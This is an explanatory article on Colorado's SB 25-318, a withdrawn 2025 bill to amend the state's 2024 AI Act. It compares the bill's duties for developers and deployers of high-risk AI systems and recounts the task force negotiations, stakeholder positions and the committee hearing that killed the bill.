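# Colorado's SB 25-318: the failed 2025 bill to amend the state's AI Act

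## What did Colorado's 2024 AI law require, and why did its own backers promise to change it?

Senate Bill 25-318 (SB 318) was a 2025 bill to amend Colorado's artificial intelligence law before companies had to comply with it. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced the bill on 28 April 2025 and had a committee shelve it a week later. He was trying to amend his own law, Senate Bill 24-205, or the Colorado AI Act (the 2024 Act), which set rules for AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The law's duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. Legislators later moved that date to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

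The 2024 Act was the first US state law this broad, and it passed in four weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's bill record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rodriguez introduced it on 10 April 2024. The Senate first passed it on 3 May by 23 votes to 11, and the House followed on 8 May, the last day of the session, by 41 to 22. Polis signed it on 17 May.

### Whom and what the Act covered

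Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys software that reads résumés and scores each applicant, and a recruiter then interviews the people with the highest scores. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as enacted, the firm that built the software is a developer, meaning a person or company doing business in Colorado that develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one. The employer is a deployer because it uses a high-risk system. It could also become a developer if it deliberately changed the software in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. The applicants are "consumers", the Act's term for any Colorado resident. Lawyers at Seyfarth warned employers in *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions* (2024) that the term included job seekers as well as customers.

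The software is "high-risk" if it is an AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer gets something, or on its cost or terms, in one of eight areas: education, employment, finance, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A substantial factor is something an AI system generates that helps with the decision and could change the outcome. Although the recruiter still chooses whom to interview, the résumé score meets that test because it helps with the choice and could change it.

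The Act excluded some tools, including systems for narrow procedural tasks and listed everyday technologies such as spreadsheets, calculators, databases and spell-checkers. But a listed technology lost its exclusion if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the exclusion did little to reassure companies unsure whether their tools met that test.

The Act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defines as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of age, colour, disability, ethnicity, race, religion, sex, veteran status or another protected trait. Because the definition includes "impact", software that marks down older applicants can meet it even if nobody at the employer or the vendor intended that result. The definition excludes a company's use of a system to test itself for bias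 or to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

### What developers and deployers had to do

Both parties owed consumers a duty of reasonable care, which meant protecting them against any risk of algorithmic discrimination that the company knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. The developer's duty covered only risks from the system's intended and contracted uses. A duty this general leaves a company unsure when it has done enough, so the Act included a rebuttable presumption. If a company met the Act's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general added, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

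The specific requirements began with the developer's paperwork. The vendor of the résumé software had to give the employer:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful uses
- summaries of the training data and an account of how the vendor had checked that data for bias
- the system's known limitations, and how the vendor had tested it for performance and discrimination
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and whatever else the employer needed for its own impact assessment

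The vendor also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks.

The employer then had to run a risk management programme, naming the people and procedures it relied on to find and reduce discrimination. The Act measured the programme against recognised standards, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency), and allowed for the employer's size. The employer also had to complete an impact assessment for each system or group of comparable systems, reviewing in writing its purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, but could hire someone else to do it.

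Before the decision, the employer had to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for and whom to contact. If the decision went against an applicant, the employer had to give the main reasons, including how far the software had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal, and a human had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible.

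Finally, both companies had to report problems. An employer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. A vendor also had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every known deployer, but its 90 days began earlier, when its own testing showed that discrimination was reasonably likely to have occurred or a deployer sent it a credible report. Neither had to disclose trade secrets, although a deployer that withheld information for that reason had to tell the consumer and explain why.

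Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, used it only for its disclosed purposes and passed on to consumers any suitable impact assessment from the developer. A 30-person firm using the same résumé software would still have owed its applicants reasonable care, notices, reasons and appeals. Some insurers, banks and health-care providers that already answered to other regulators had separate exemptions.

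### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so applicants could not sue under it, but they could still bring claims under other laws, including existing discrimination law. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice. Colorado's consumer protection statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer or transaction involved as a separate violation. An earlier act had raised that maximum from $2,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* summary. An employer that failed to notify 300 applicants could therefore face up to $6 million in penalties.

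A company sued by the attorney general had one defence. It had to prove that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it had otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

### The signing statement

Polis signed the Act "with reservations", which he explained in a letter to legislators the same day. He called the Act a "complex compliance regime" and feared that a patchwork of state rules would deter innovation and competition. He would have preferred a federal law that overrode Colorado's. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) quotes his objection that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one worked by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to re-examine this basis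 for liability before 2026.

In employment, at least, the contrast is less sharp than Polis suggested. Even a hostile commentary on JD Supra (2024) assumed that lawyers and statisticians already run "adverse impact" analyses under Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. It objected that Colorado would require companies to look for discriminatory results in advance, while federal law does not require employers to run such analyses. This seems to describe what was new more accurately than Polis did.

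Polis signed the bill even though he thought it too heavy. He had told reporters earlier in May that the start date left "ample time" for improvements, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. His administration had wanted a task force instead of a law, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), but Rodriguez had refused, even after a matching bill in Connecticut ran into a veto threat. The attorney general's office, which was responsible for enforcing the Act, had the opposite concern and testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

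Groups outside government were split in much the same way. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group of more than 300 companies, told Polis that legislators had "rushed" the bill, that its definition of AI could describe all software, and that rejected consumers would appeal simply because they had lost. The complaint about the definition was overstated, since nearly all the duties applied only to high-risk systems. The complaint about appeals was accurate, because consumers could appeal adverse consequential decisions in general without alleging discrimination. In *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a joint letter published by the American Financial Services Association, business groups told Polis a week after the signing that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed". Consumer advocates wanted a stricter law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology,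 a digital rights nonprofit, called the enforcement provisions "very weak" and the small-business exemption far too broad, while Consumer Reports applauded the signing and urged legislators to strengthen the Act before it took effect.

### The letter of 13 June 2024

Four weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published an open letter addressed to the technology industry, consumers and anyone else who cared about AI. In it Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) gave their reason for reopening the law. Colorado businesses had told them that a broad definition of AI, together with duties to disclose in advance, could impose prohibitive costs, cost jobs and make it harder to raise capital. They promised to work on five areas:

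1. narrowing the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones, in line with federal measures and other states' frameworks
2. concentrating regulation on developers of high-risk systems, and not on smaller companies that use AI inside software bought from others
3. replacing proactive disclosure with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact
4. "making clear" that a consumer's right of appeal means taking a complaint to the attorney general
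5. considering other ways to make the state welcoming to innovation, especially for early-stage companies, while preventing discrimination

Some of the changes that the signatories presented as improvements would have undone central parts of the Act. The Act mostly required disclosure before any harm occurred. The enacted text also let people appeal to the deployer, with review by a person there where feasible. Sending complaints to the attorney general instead would have replaced that right, however the letter worded it. In the résumé case, a smaller employer would have shifted much of its responsibility to the vendor, and a rejected applicant would have lost the chance to have a person at the company review the decision. The letter did not address Polis's objection about intent, perhaps because the three could not agree on it.

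They also said they were open to delaying the law so that Colorado's rules could match those of other states. None of these statements was binding. The legislature could not change the Act before it reconvened in January 2025 unless it held a special session, which The Colorado Sun (2024) considered highly unlikely at the time.

### The task force and its four groups of disputes

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which legislators had created in the same session through the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), did much of the negotiating. Of its 26 seats, four went to legislators and one each to the attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or their designees. The other twenty went to outside interests, including labour, civil liberties, disability and consumer groups on one side and developers, deployers and business associations on the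 other, along with academics, schools and law enforcement. Rodriguez chaired the task force, and Representative Brianna Titone, a House sponsor of the Act, was vice chair. Scherer had a seat, as did Ruthie Barko of TechNet, an industry group.

The task force met six times. It held an organisational meeting on 29 August 2024 and heard about definitions of AI and other states' legislation on 16 September. It then heard from technology companies and public interest groups on 21 October, state agencies on 13 November, and trade associations and consumer advocates on 20 December. The members discussed their recommendations on 31 January 2025.

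*Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a copy of the Act marked up in December by the software industry association BSA, gives a sense of how far apart the sides were. BSA proposed that a system count as high-risk only if someone had specifically designed or modified it to make consequential decisions. Under that definition, a recruiter who asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés would probably have been outside the Act. BSA also struck out the developer's duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general.

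The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force drafted no amendments in its *Report and Recommendations* (2025). It sorted the proposed changes into four groups by how close the parties were to agreement. The parties apparently agreed on a "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the task force did not name. Agreement seemed achievable, given time, on the definition of consequential decisions, the lists of exemptions, the documents developers must give deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.

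A harder group of changes depended on one another. For example, the parties might agree on a definition of algorithmic discrimination only once they had settled what companies must do to prevent it. Likewise, industry's wish to report less to the attorney general was tied to how much companies would have to tell consumers directly.

That left the issues of "firm disagreement", on which the task force made no substantive recommendation. It gave seven examples:

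- **Substantial factor:** how to define the term, and so which systems the Act covers.
- **Duty of care:** how it should work for developers and deployers, and whether to keep it or substitute something stricter or looser.
- **Small businesses:** whether to retain, shrink or expand the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees.
- **Opportunity to cure:** whether companies should get a chance to fix some violations before the attorney general acts. Industry wanted one, while public interest groups thought it would weaken deterrence, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025).
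- **Trade secrets:** how much companies may withhold.
- **Right to appeal:** whether and how to revise it.
- **Rules and timing:** how far the attorney general's rule-making power should extend, and potentially when the law should start.

The newsletter Byte Back described a final meeting at which the two camps still disagreed widely. Some members wanted to extend the small-business exemption to developers. Titone replied that what matters is the size of a company's impact, since a small start-up can affect millions of people. Industry members warned that disclosure could reveal proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries, and public interest members answered that the disclosures were limited and meant to show compliance. Rodriguez assured the members that talks would continue and that the Act would eventually be amended. He introduced SB 318 nine days before the 2025 session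 was due to end on 7 May.

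## What would SB 25-318 have changed?

SB 318 would have removed the 2024 Act's general duty to prevent discrimination. It would have kept most of the specific duties but applied them later and to fewer companies. Consumers would have received fuller notices but a weaker right of appeal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) ran to 36 pages when it was introduced on 28 April 2025. The official bill record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), contains no later version. Rodriguez did give the committee a replacement text at the hearing on 5 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025).

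| Subject | 2024 Act | SB 318 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group | Use of an AI system that results in a violation of existing anti-discrimination law |
| General duty | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None, but the attorney general could still demand records |
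| Size limit for the small-deployer exemption | Fewer than 50 employees | Fewer than 500 worldwide from January 2027, 250 from April 2028 and 100 from April 2029 |
| Software used only for outside hiring | No special rule | Separate exemption, at first for employers of any size |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, data correction and appeal | Any system that is a substantial factor in a decision | Only systems used without meaningful human involvement |
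| Grounds for appeal | Any adverse consequential decision | Wrong personal data, or unlawful information or inferences |
| Notice after an adverse decision | No deadline | Within 30 days, with more detail |
| Defence for a corrected violation | No time limit or cap on people affected | Cured in seven days, fewer than 1,000 consumers affected, no negligence |
| Start of duties | 1 February 2026 | 1 May 2026 for consumer notices, 1 January 2027 for most other duties |

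### What the bill loosened

The new definition of algorithmic discrimination listed six laws as examples, including Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The attorney general would have had to identify a law that the use of the system had broken. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, interprets this in *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* (2025) as removing "disparate impact", which means unequal results without proof of intent. That seems too strong, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act already covers some unintended disparities in employment, and violating it would have met the new definition. The change would have mattered more in areas where existing law covers only intentional discrimination.

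Repealing the duty of reasonable care would have changed the Act more. The bill would also have removed the presumption in favour of companies that followed the specific rules, since it had no purpose without the duty, leaving only a set of procedures. An employer whose résumé software marked down older applicants could still have faced a claim under age discrimination law, but the attorney general could have sued under the Act only over a procedural failure, such as a missing notice, impact assessment or annual review.

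The bill would also have ended the requirement that developers and deployers report discrimination to the attorney general. Developers would still have had to describe their systems' known discrimination risks in the documents they gave customers, but they would no longer have had a 90-day deadline for telling customers about newly discovered problems. The attorney general could still have demanded those documents, and developers and deployers would have had to keep their records for at least three years after they stopped selling or using a system.

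Several groups of developers would have escaped some or all of their duties:

- A developer that released its model weights (the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output) under a free and open licence would have had no developer duties, except to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system. It also had to publish enough information for an expert to use the weights.
- From January 2027 the same exemption would have covered a developer that did not promote its system for consequential decisions, or whose contracts ruled out that use. Because the text joined these conditions with "or", a contractual disclaimer alone might have been enough.
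- A start-up with less than $10 million from outside investors, less than $5 million in annual revenue and less than five years of trading could have skipped the public summary and the documents on testing and data governance. Its customers could use its systems for at most 10,000 consequential decisions a year, a limit that fell to 5,000 in April 2028 and 2,500 in April 2029. The exemption ended in March 2030.
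- A developer whose scores counted as consumer reports under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would have been exempt for those scores if it complied with that law.

The bill would have kept the eight areas of consequential decisions but narrowed finance to personal loans, consumer credit and ordinary banking, and housing to the purchase or rental of a primary residence. These and other changes of scope would have had a small effect on the state's own budget. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025) found no change in spending in its preliminary version of 29 April. The 1 May revision showed a cut of $60,661 in the Judicial Department's appropriation for 2025–26, on the grounds that the bill made clear that probation computer systems were not high-risk, and the final version in August kept that figure. The note did not identify the clause that excluded those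 systems. But the bill's new definition of an essential government service included "compliance monitoring" and "enforcement of laws", which could suggest that probation systems were covered.

SB 318 would have raised the size limit for the small-deployer exemption. It would also have exempted small deployers from data correction and appeals, which the 2024 Act required them to offer. The conditions on training data, intended uses and passing on the vendor's impact assessment would largely have remained. If another company in the same corporate group supplied or paid for the system, the deployer would have had to count the whole group's employees.

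It is unclear whether small deployers would have kept their exemption from impact assessments. The bill's list of exempt duties appears to omit impact assessments, but the clause requiring them still refers to the exemption. MultiState assumes the exemption survived.

The hiring exemption was broader. An employer that used a system solely to find or hire outside candidates would have been exempt from all deployer duties, including notices, if it used the system as the vendor intended and passed on any suitable impact assessment from the vendor. Employers of any size could have qualified from April 2026. The exemption would then have narrowed to employers with fewer than 500 employees in April 2027, fewer than 250 in April 2029 and fewer than 15 in April 2030.

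For deployers of every size, the bill would also have limited four duties (the risk programme, the impact assessment, data correction and appeal) to systems that made a decision or were its "principal basis". It defined the latter as using a system's output to make a decision "without meaningful human involvement". A person was meaningfully involved if they seriously considered the data that the system used or produced and had the authority to change or influence the outcome. A recruiter who read every application alongside its score would probably have met that test, but one who opened only the highest-scoring applications probably would not, at least for the applicants whose files nobody read.

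BCLP's *Proposed Amendments to the Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's summary, correctly notes that the new test is much narrower than the "substantial factor" test. In the introduced text, consumer notices and the public website statement still applied to any system that was a substantial factor, even if a person made the final choice. MultiState's description of the new test as a limit on the law's obligations generally is therefore too broad.

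The bill would have narrowed the right of appeal in two other ways. Consumers could have appealed only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences, and no longer simply because the system had assessed them poorly. The bill would also have excluded "competitive" decisions, where choosing one person means rejecting another, and "time-limited" decisions, which concern opportunities with an end date set before the decision process began. An employer that announced a closing date for a vacancy might therefore have avoided appeals even while the job was open.

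### What the bill tightened

SB 318 would have required deployers to tell consumers much more about how a system worked. The notice required by the 2024 Act would also have had to give the product's trade name, identify its developer and describe the respective roles of the system and any people in the process. Deployers would have had to explain which personal aspects the system assessed, such as health, reliability or movements, how it assessed them and why they were relevant. People with disabilities would have received enough information to judge whether they needed an accommodation and to know how to request one.

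The bill would have given deployers 30 days after an adverse decision to send the consumer a single notice giving the main reasons, the system's contribution, and the categories and sources of data that had counted against the consumer. It also defined "adverse" for the first time, and included job or service offers on materially worse terms than the best available to a substantial share of the deployer's consumers. A borrower who received a loan at a poor rate could therefore have been entitled to an explanation.

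A deployer that could not make these disclosures accurately would have had to stop using the system for consequential decisions. This would have given employers a reason to avoid software whose vendor would not explain it. It could also have made compliance harder for companies using open-weight models, because the models' developers would have had no duty to explain them. The effect on trade secrets is harder to predict, since the bill would still have let deployers withhold them if they stated the basis for doing so and disclosed everything else.

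Impact assessments would have covered more than discrimination. Deployers would have had to consider whether a system could:

- limit access for people who are pregnant, breastfeeding or disabled
- involve an unfair or deceptive trade practice
- break labour laws, including those on wages, safety and the right to organise
- violate the Colorado Privacy Act

Deployers would have had to assess each system before first using it, or by 1 January 2027 if that was later, and then once a year. The assessments would also have had to describe the system's validity, reliability and data sources, but the bill would have dropped the extra assessment required after a substantial modification.

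Under SB 318, a person who changed someone else's AI system would have taken on developer duties more easily. The bill dropped the condition that the change must create a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, as long as the system made consequential decisions or was a substantial factor in them. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, reads the bill as leaving only the original creators with developer duties, but the bill's definition of a developer expressly includes a person who "modifies" such a system.

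SB 318 would have repealed several of the 2024 Act's exemptions. These covered many systems that a federal agency had approved or that met equivalent federal standards, research supporting applications for federal approval, some work under federal contracts and certain health-care recommendations. The bill would also have removed the exemption for obligations that adversely affect people's rights, including free speech. It would have replaced these with narrower exemptions for systems needed to comply with federal law and systems that a federal agency had specifically approved for making a consequential decision. Tools for narrow procedural tasks, which the 2024 Act excluded outright, would have lost that exemption whenever they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Banks could still have relied on their own regulators' rules, but only if those rules required them to tell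 affected consumers about the system and its data.

The bill would have made the defence for companies that corrected their own violations much harder to use. A company would have had to discover the violation through adversarial testing or internal review, since user feedback would no longer have counted, and then cure it within seven days. It would also have had to show that it had otherwise complied with the Act and a recognised risk framework, and that the violation was inadvertent, involved no negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers. An employer that promptly fixed a faulty notice would therefore have had no defence if 1,200 applicants had already received it.

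### A 300-employee firm from 2026 to 2030

The new duties would have started in stages. Consumer notices, data correction and appeals would have been required from 1 May 2026. Developers' documents, risk programmes, impact assessments, public website statements and the general duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system would have followed on 1 January 2027. The attorney general could not have investigated or enforced anything before 2027, so the May 2026 duties would have been unenforceable for their first eight months.

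The table compares a hypothetical property company's duties under SB 318 with those under the 2024 Act as it stood in April 2025. The company has 300 employees worldwide and no parent company. It buys one product to screen job applicants and another to screen people who want to rent its flats as their main home. It uses both as their vendors intended, trains neither on its own data and passes on any suitable impact assessments. "Full duties" under SB 318 means notices and a public website statement, plus a risk programme, impact assessments, data correction and a limited appeal if no person is meaningfully involved.

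| Period | 2024 Act, both uses | SB 318, job applicants | SB 318, tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | All deployer duties | Nothing | Nothing |
| May to December 2026 | All deployer duties | Nothing | Notices, plus correction and limited appeal if no person is meaningfully involved |
| January 2027 to March 2028 | All deployer duties | Nothing | Notices, and possibly impact assessments |
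| April 2028 to March 2029 | All deployer duties | Nothing | Full duties |
| April 2029 to December 2030 | All deployer duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Under the 2024 Act, the firm would have had to meet every deployer duty for both products from the start, because it would have been well above the 50-employee limit.

On the most natural reading of SB 318, the firm would have had heavier duties towards tenants in 2026 than in 2027, because the correction and appeal duties would have begun in May 2026, while the size exemption's first employee limit starts in January 2027. The firm would have lost the exemption in April 2028, when the limit fell to 250 employees. It would have had no duties in hiring until April 2029.

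Much of the relief would therefore have been temporary for a firm of this size. A company with 60 employees would have gained more, because it would have stayed below the general limit of 100 indefinitely. But it would have had to notify job applicants once the hiring limit fell to 15 in April 2030.

Suppose the screening software rejects an applicant because it has recorded the wrong employment history, and the firm then fills the job. Under the 2024 Act the applicant could appeal, but the Act did not specify what the employer must do if the appeal succeeded, so the applicant might win and still not get the job. Under SB 318 the applicant could not have appealed at all. The hiring exemption would have blocked the appeal until April 2029. After that, the rejection would have counted as a competitive decision, which could not be appealed. The bill's example of such a decision is a job with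 "no remaining openings". The same rule could have stopped a rejected tenant from appealing once someone else had rented the only available flat. From April 2029 the job applicant would have received reasons for the rejection and, if no person had been meaningfully involved, a chance to correct the data.

### How the bill compared with the June 2024 letter

In their June 2024 letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to work on five points. SB 318 would have done most for early-stage companies, through its start-up and open-weight exemptions. It would also have delayed the Act, an option the letter had left open.

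Despite the promise in the letter to narrow the definition of AI systems, the bill left that definition unchanged and instead narrowed the set of decisions and uses that triggered the main duties. For most companies the effect would have been similar, because whether a system met the definition mattered little if it played no part in a consequential decision.

The three signatories had also wanted to focus regulation on developers and spare smaller companies that used other firms' software. The bill would have given small deployers more generous exemptions, but it would also have removed some of developers' duties and required the remaining deployers to write longer notices and broader assessments. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that deployers would "end up carrying more weight than under the existing law". This is true of what they would have had to tell consumers, but a deployer whose staff reviewed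 each decision would have been exempt from the risk programme and the impact assessment.

The bill would have removed some disclosure requirements and expanded others. Ending the reports to the attorney general was consistent with the after-the-fact investigation favored in the letter, but requiring longer notices before each decision was not.

The bill would have kept appeals with the deployer and reduced the number of people who could bring one. The letter had proposed sending appeals to the attorney general instead.

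## Why was the bill withdrawn, and why did a delay fail the next night?

Rodriguez withdrew SB 318 on 5 May 2025, after no witness supported it at a hearing that lasted less than an hour. The next night, House members tried to delay the 2024 Act by amending a bill about the attorney general's office. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the Act and SB 318 in the House, kept talking until that bill could no longer pass.

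### What each side wanted

Start-up founders and investors objected to the bill's contents and its timing. Seth Sternberg, who ran the technology firm Honor and sat on the task force, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the bill was "a last minute, poorly executed patch" that would reduce employment. Bryan Leach, chief executive of the Denver shopping-app company Ibotta, complained to The Colorado Sun that the public had only about a week to read it. He also thought the bill broke the promises in the June 2024 letter and raised costs for small businesses. He was partly right about costs, because small companies would have had to write longer notices, though many would have been exempt from other duties. Leach wanted a one-year delay so that legislators could decide whether to implement, revise or repeal the Act.

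Chris Erickson, co-founder of the Denver venture capital firm Range Ventures, was more worried about ordinary employers. He argued in Colorado Politics' *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* (2025) that a business that bought software to screen résumés would have to set up an expensive risk management system or stop using the software. That was a fair description of the 2024 Act, but SB 318 would at first have exempted most such employers. Erickson also feared that rules that existed nowhere else could hurt Colorado's reputation and lead investors, and national employers hiring remote staff, to avoid the state. AI companies had received 43% of Colorado's venture capital the previous year.

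Other states had held back. Connecticut's bill, which inspired Rodriguez's, stalled in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a similar Virginia bill in March 2025. The Colorado Sun also counted a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in autumn 2024. If this was SB 1047, the comparison is weak, because that bill concerned catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models, not discrimination. Connecticut's Senate passed a new bill on 14 May 2025, but only after removing many of the duties on developers and deployers, according to *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) by CBIA, a business association. The other states' caution was a reasonable argument for delaying Colorado's law but a poor one against SB 318, because defeating the bill would leave Colorado with the stricter 2024 Act.

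Most large companies and trade groups wanted to amend the bill rather than defeat it. The lobbying records on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), list Google, Amazon, Salesforce and the industry group TechNet as "amending". The Colorado Technology Association and T-Mobile registered against the bill, as did two groups from outside business, the state's police chiefs and the Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association. Only the health insurer Cigna registered support.

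TechNet wanted narrower appeals, a clearer definition of consequential decisions, firmer legal protection for companies that followed the rules, and more time to correct violations, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). SB 318 had already narrowed appeals considerably. TechNet had a stronger case for more correction time, given the bill's new seven-day limit.

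Schools and universities objected mainly to the Act itself. The public colleges warned legislators that it could stifle research and push graduates out of the state, but they asked only for relief from "unnecessary and onerous requirements" and proposed no wording. School groups feared that they would have to spend scarce money on compliance "simply for using everyday software". Both told Colorado Politics that the negotiators had excluded them. Rodriguez replied that they had never brought him their concerns, and the task force had seats for academics and schools.

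Labour and consumer groups disliked the bill but were more willing to accept it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Colorado Sun that industry had won nearly all the changes it wanted, but that the law's foundation was "still there" and this might be the best available deal. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports called it a "quintessential compromise bill". Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, took a neutral position at the hearing but complained that industry had got "90% of what they wanted" and still refused to agree. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor who served on the task force, saw no win on his first reading for people who wanted more accountability, though he seems to have overlooked the longer consumer notices.

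Attorney General Phil Weiser sided with those who wanted more time. His written testimony, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), called the introduced bill "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it before the session ended. He argued that deployers should perhaps begin by disclosing their use of AI in consequential decisions, without having to write impact assessments, because so much ordinary software now used AI. He thought developers were better placed to assess their products because they knew what the products were for, although he wanted to exempt start-ups. He also warned that the deployer duties would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. That objection is hard to dismiss, since deployers could include any employer, landlord or school that bought the software.

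### Would the bill have covered every card payment?

Jenifer Waller, president of the Colorado Bankers Association, raised the most specific objection. She testified that banks would have to notify customers whenever they blocked a payment because of fraud, and that the bill covered every approved or denied transaction on credit cards, debit cards and checking accounts. She put the previous year's credit card fraud at $275 million. Her claim about the bill was too broad, but its wording gave banks reason to worry.

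The introduced text, published by the Colorado General Assembly, listed banking services for individuals among the subjects of consequential decisions and included "banking transactions". It defined that phrase using Colorado Revised Statutes' *Section 11-101-401 Definitions*, which covers withdrawals, transfers and payments that a customer starts at an electronic terminal away from the bank. A debit card payment in a shop could fit that description. But a decision counted as consequential only if it affected the customer significantly, as blocking a rent payment might and approving a coffee purchase probably would not.

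Waller was right that the exemption for anti-fraud systems would not have helped much. If a payment mattered enough that blocking it was a consequential decision, the software that blocked it would have been at least a substantial factor in that decision, and so would have lost the exemption.

Waller also said the bill had changed "consequential decision" to include the denial of a good or service. The introduced text used that wording to define an "adverse" decision, which determined who would receive an explanation afterwards. It did not make more decisions consequential. Waller may have been referring to the replacement text that Rodriguez had distributed shortly before she testified.

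If a payment was covered, the bank would have had to notify the customer before making its decision and again after a refusal. It could not have avoided sending these notices by relying on its own regulator's rules. Another clause protected companies' ability to prevent and respond to fraud, but it is unclear whether having to send notices would have restricted that ability. A sentence excluding routine payment checks would probably have solved most of the problem, which is consistent with the bankers asking for amendments rather than the bill's defeat.

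### The hearing on 5 May

The Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee took up SB 318 at 11:23 a.m. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, Rodriguez first distributed amendment L.017, a strike-below amendment, which replaces all the text below a bill's enacting clause. Nine witnesses testified. Five opposed the bill, four from the Colorado Technology Association and one from the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, although the chamber had registered as seeking amendments. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the bankers asked for changes, and Forseth was neutral. McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025) mentions stakeholders in favour of the bill, but the official witness list includes none.

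The Colorado Sun reported that L.017 would have moved the law's start from 1 February to 14 April 2026. The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025) gives the new date as 1 April. Neither report makes clear whether L.017 kept the rest of SB 318. The official summary describes it only as a strike-below amendment, which can restate most of a bill with changes or reduce it to a single provision.

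Some signs suggest that Rodriguez had reduced the bill to a short delay. The Colorado Sun said he wanted to give the parties more time to work out changes, and 14 April would have been exactly three months after the start of the 2026 session. But witnesses criticised the bill's detailed provisions, and Rodriguez defended it as an improvement. The witnesses may have prepared their testimony for the introduced version, so this does not settle the question.

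The Colorado Technology Association, the state's main technology trade group, had spent a year criticising the law. Its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, asked the committee to postpone the law until the end of 2026. Rodriguez asked her whether SB 318 was "an improvement in the direction we're going". She replied that the association had put that question to its board, and that if the board had thought the bill better, the association would have asked for amendments instead of opposing it.

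Republican Senator Mark Baisley then offered amendment L.014, which The Denver Gazette described as a delay until January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) shows that all three Republicans voted for it and all four Democrats, including Rodriguez, voted against it. The Denver Gazette was therefore wrong to report that the committee considered neither L.014 nor L.017, although L.017 never came to a vote. Thirty-nine seconds after the vote on L.014, the record shows Rodriguez's motion to postpone SB 318 indefinitely, the legislature's term for killing a bill in committee. The motion passed 5 to 2, with Republican Larry Liston joining the Democrats.

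### Six Democrats ask for a delay

The decision appeared to surprise Governor Polis, who told The Colorado Sun that afternoon that he had no update on the bill. Later that day he and five other Democrats sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the Act until January 2027. The other signatories were Weiser, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen. They wanted time for consumer advocates, businesses and other states to work on a "balanced, future-ready framework".

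Monday 5 May was the last day legislators could introduce a new bill and still pass it before Wednesday's adjournment. The House had stopped work at about 5 p.m., and senators were in the middle of a long debate on another subject, so supporters of a delay looked for a bill that was already close to passing.

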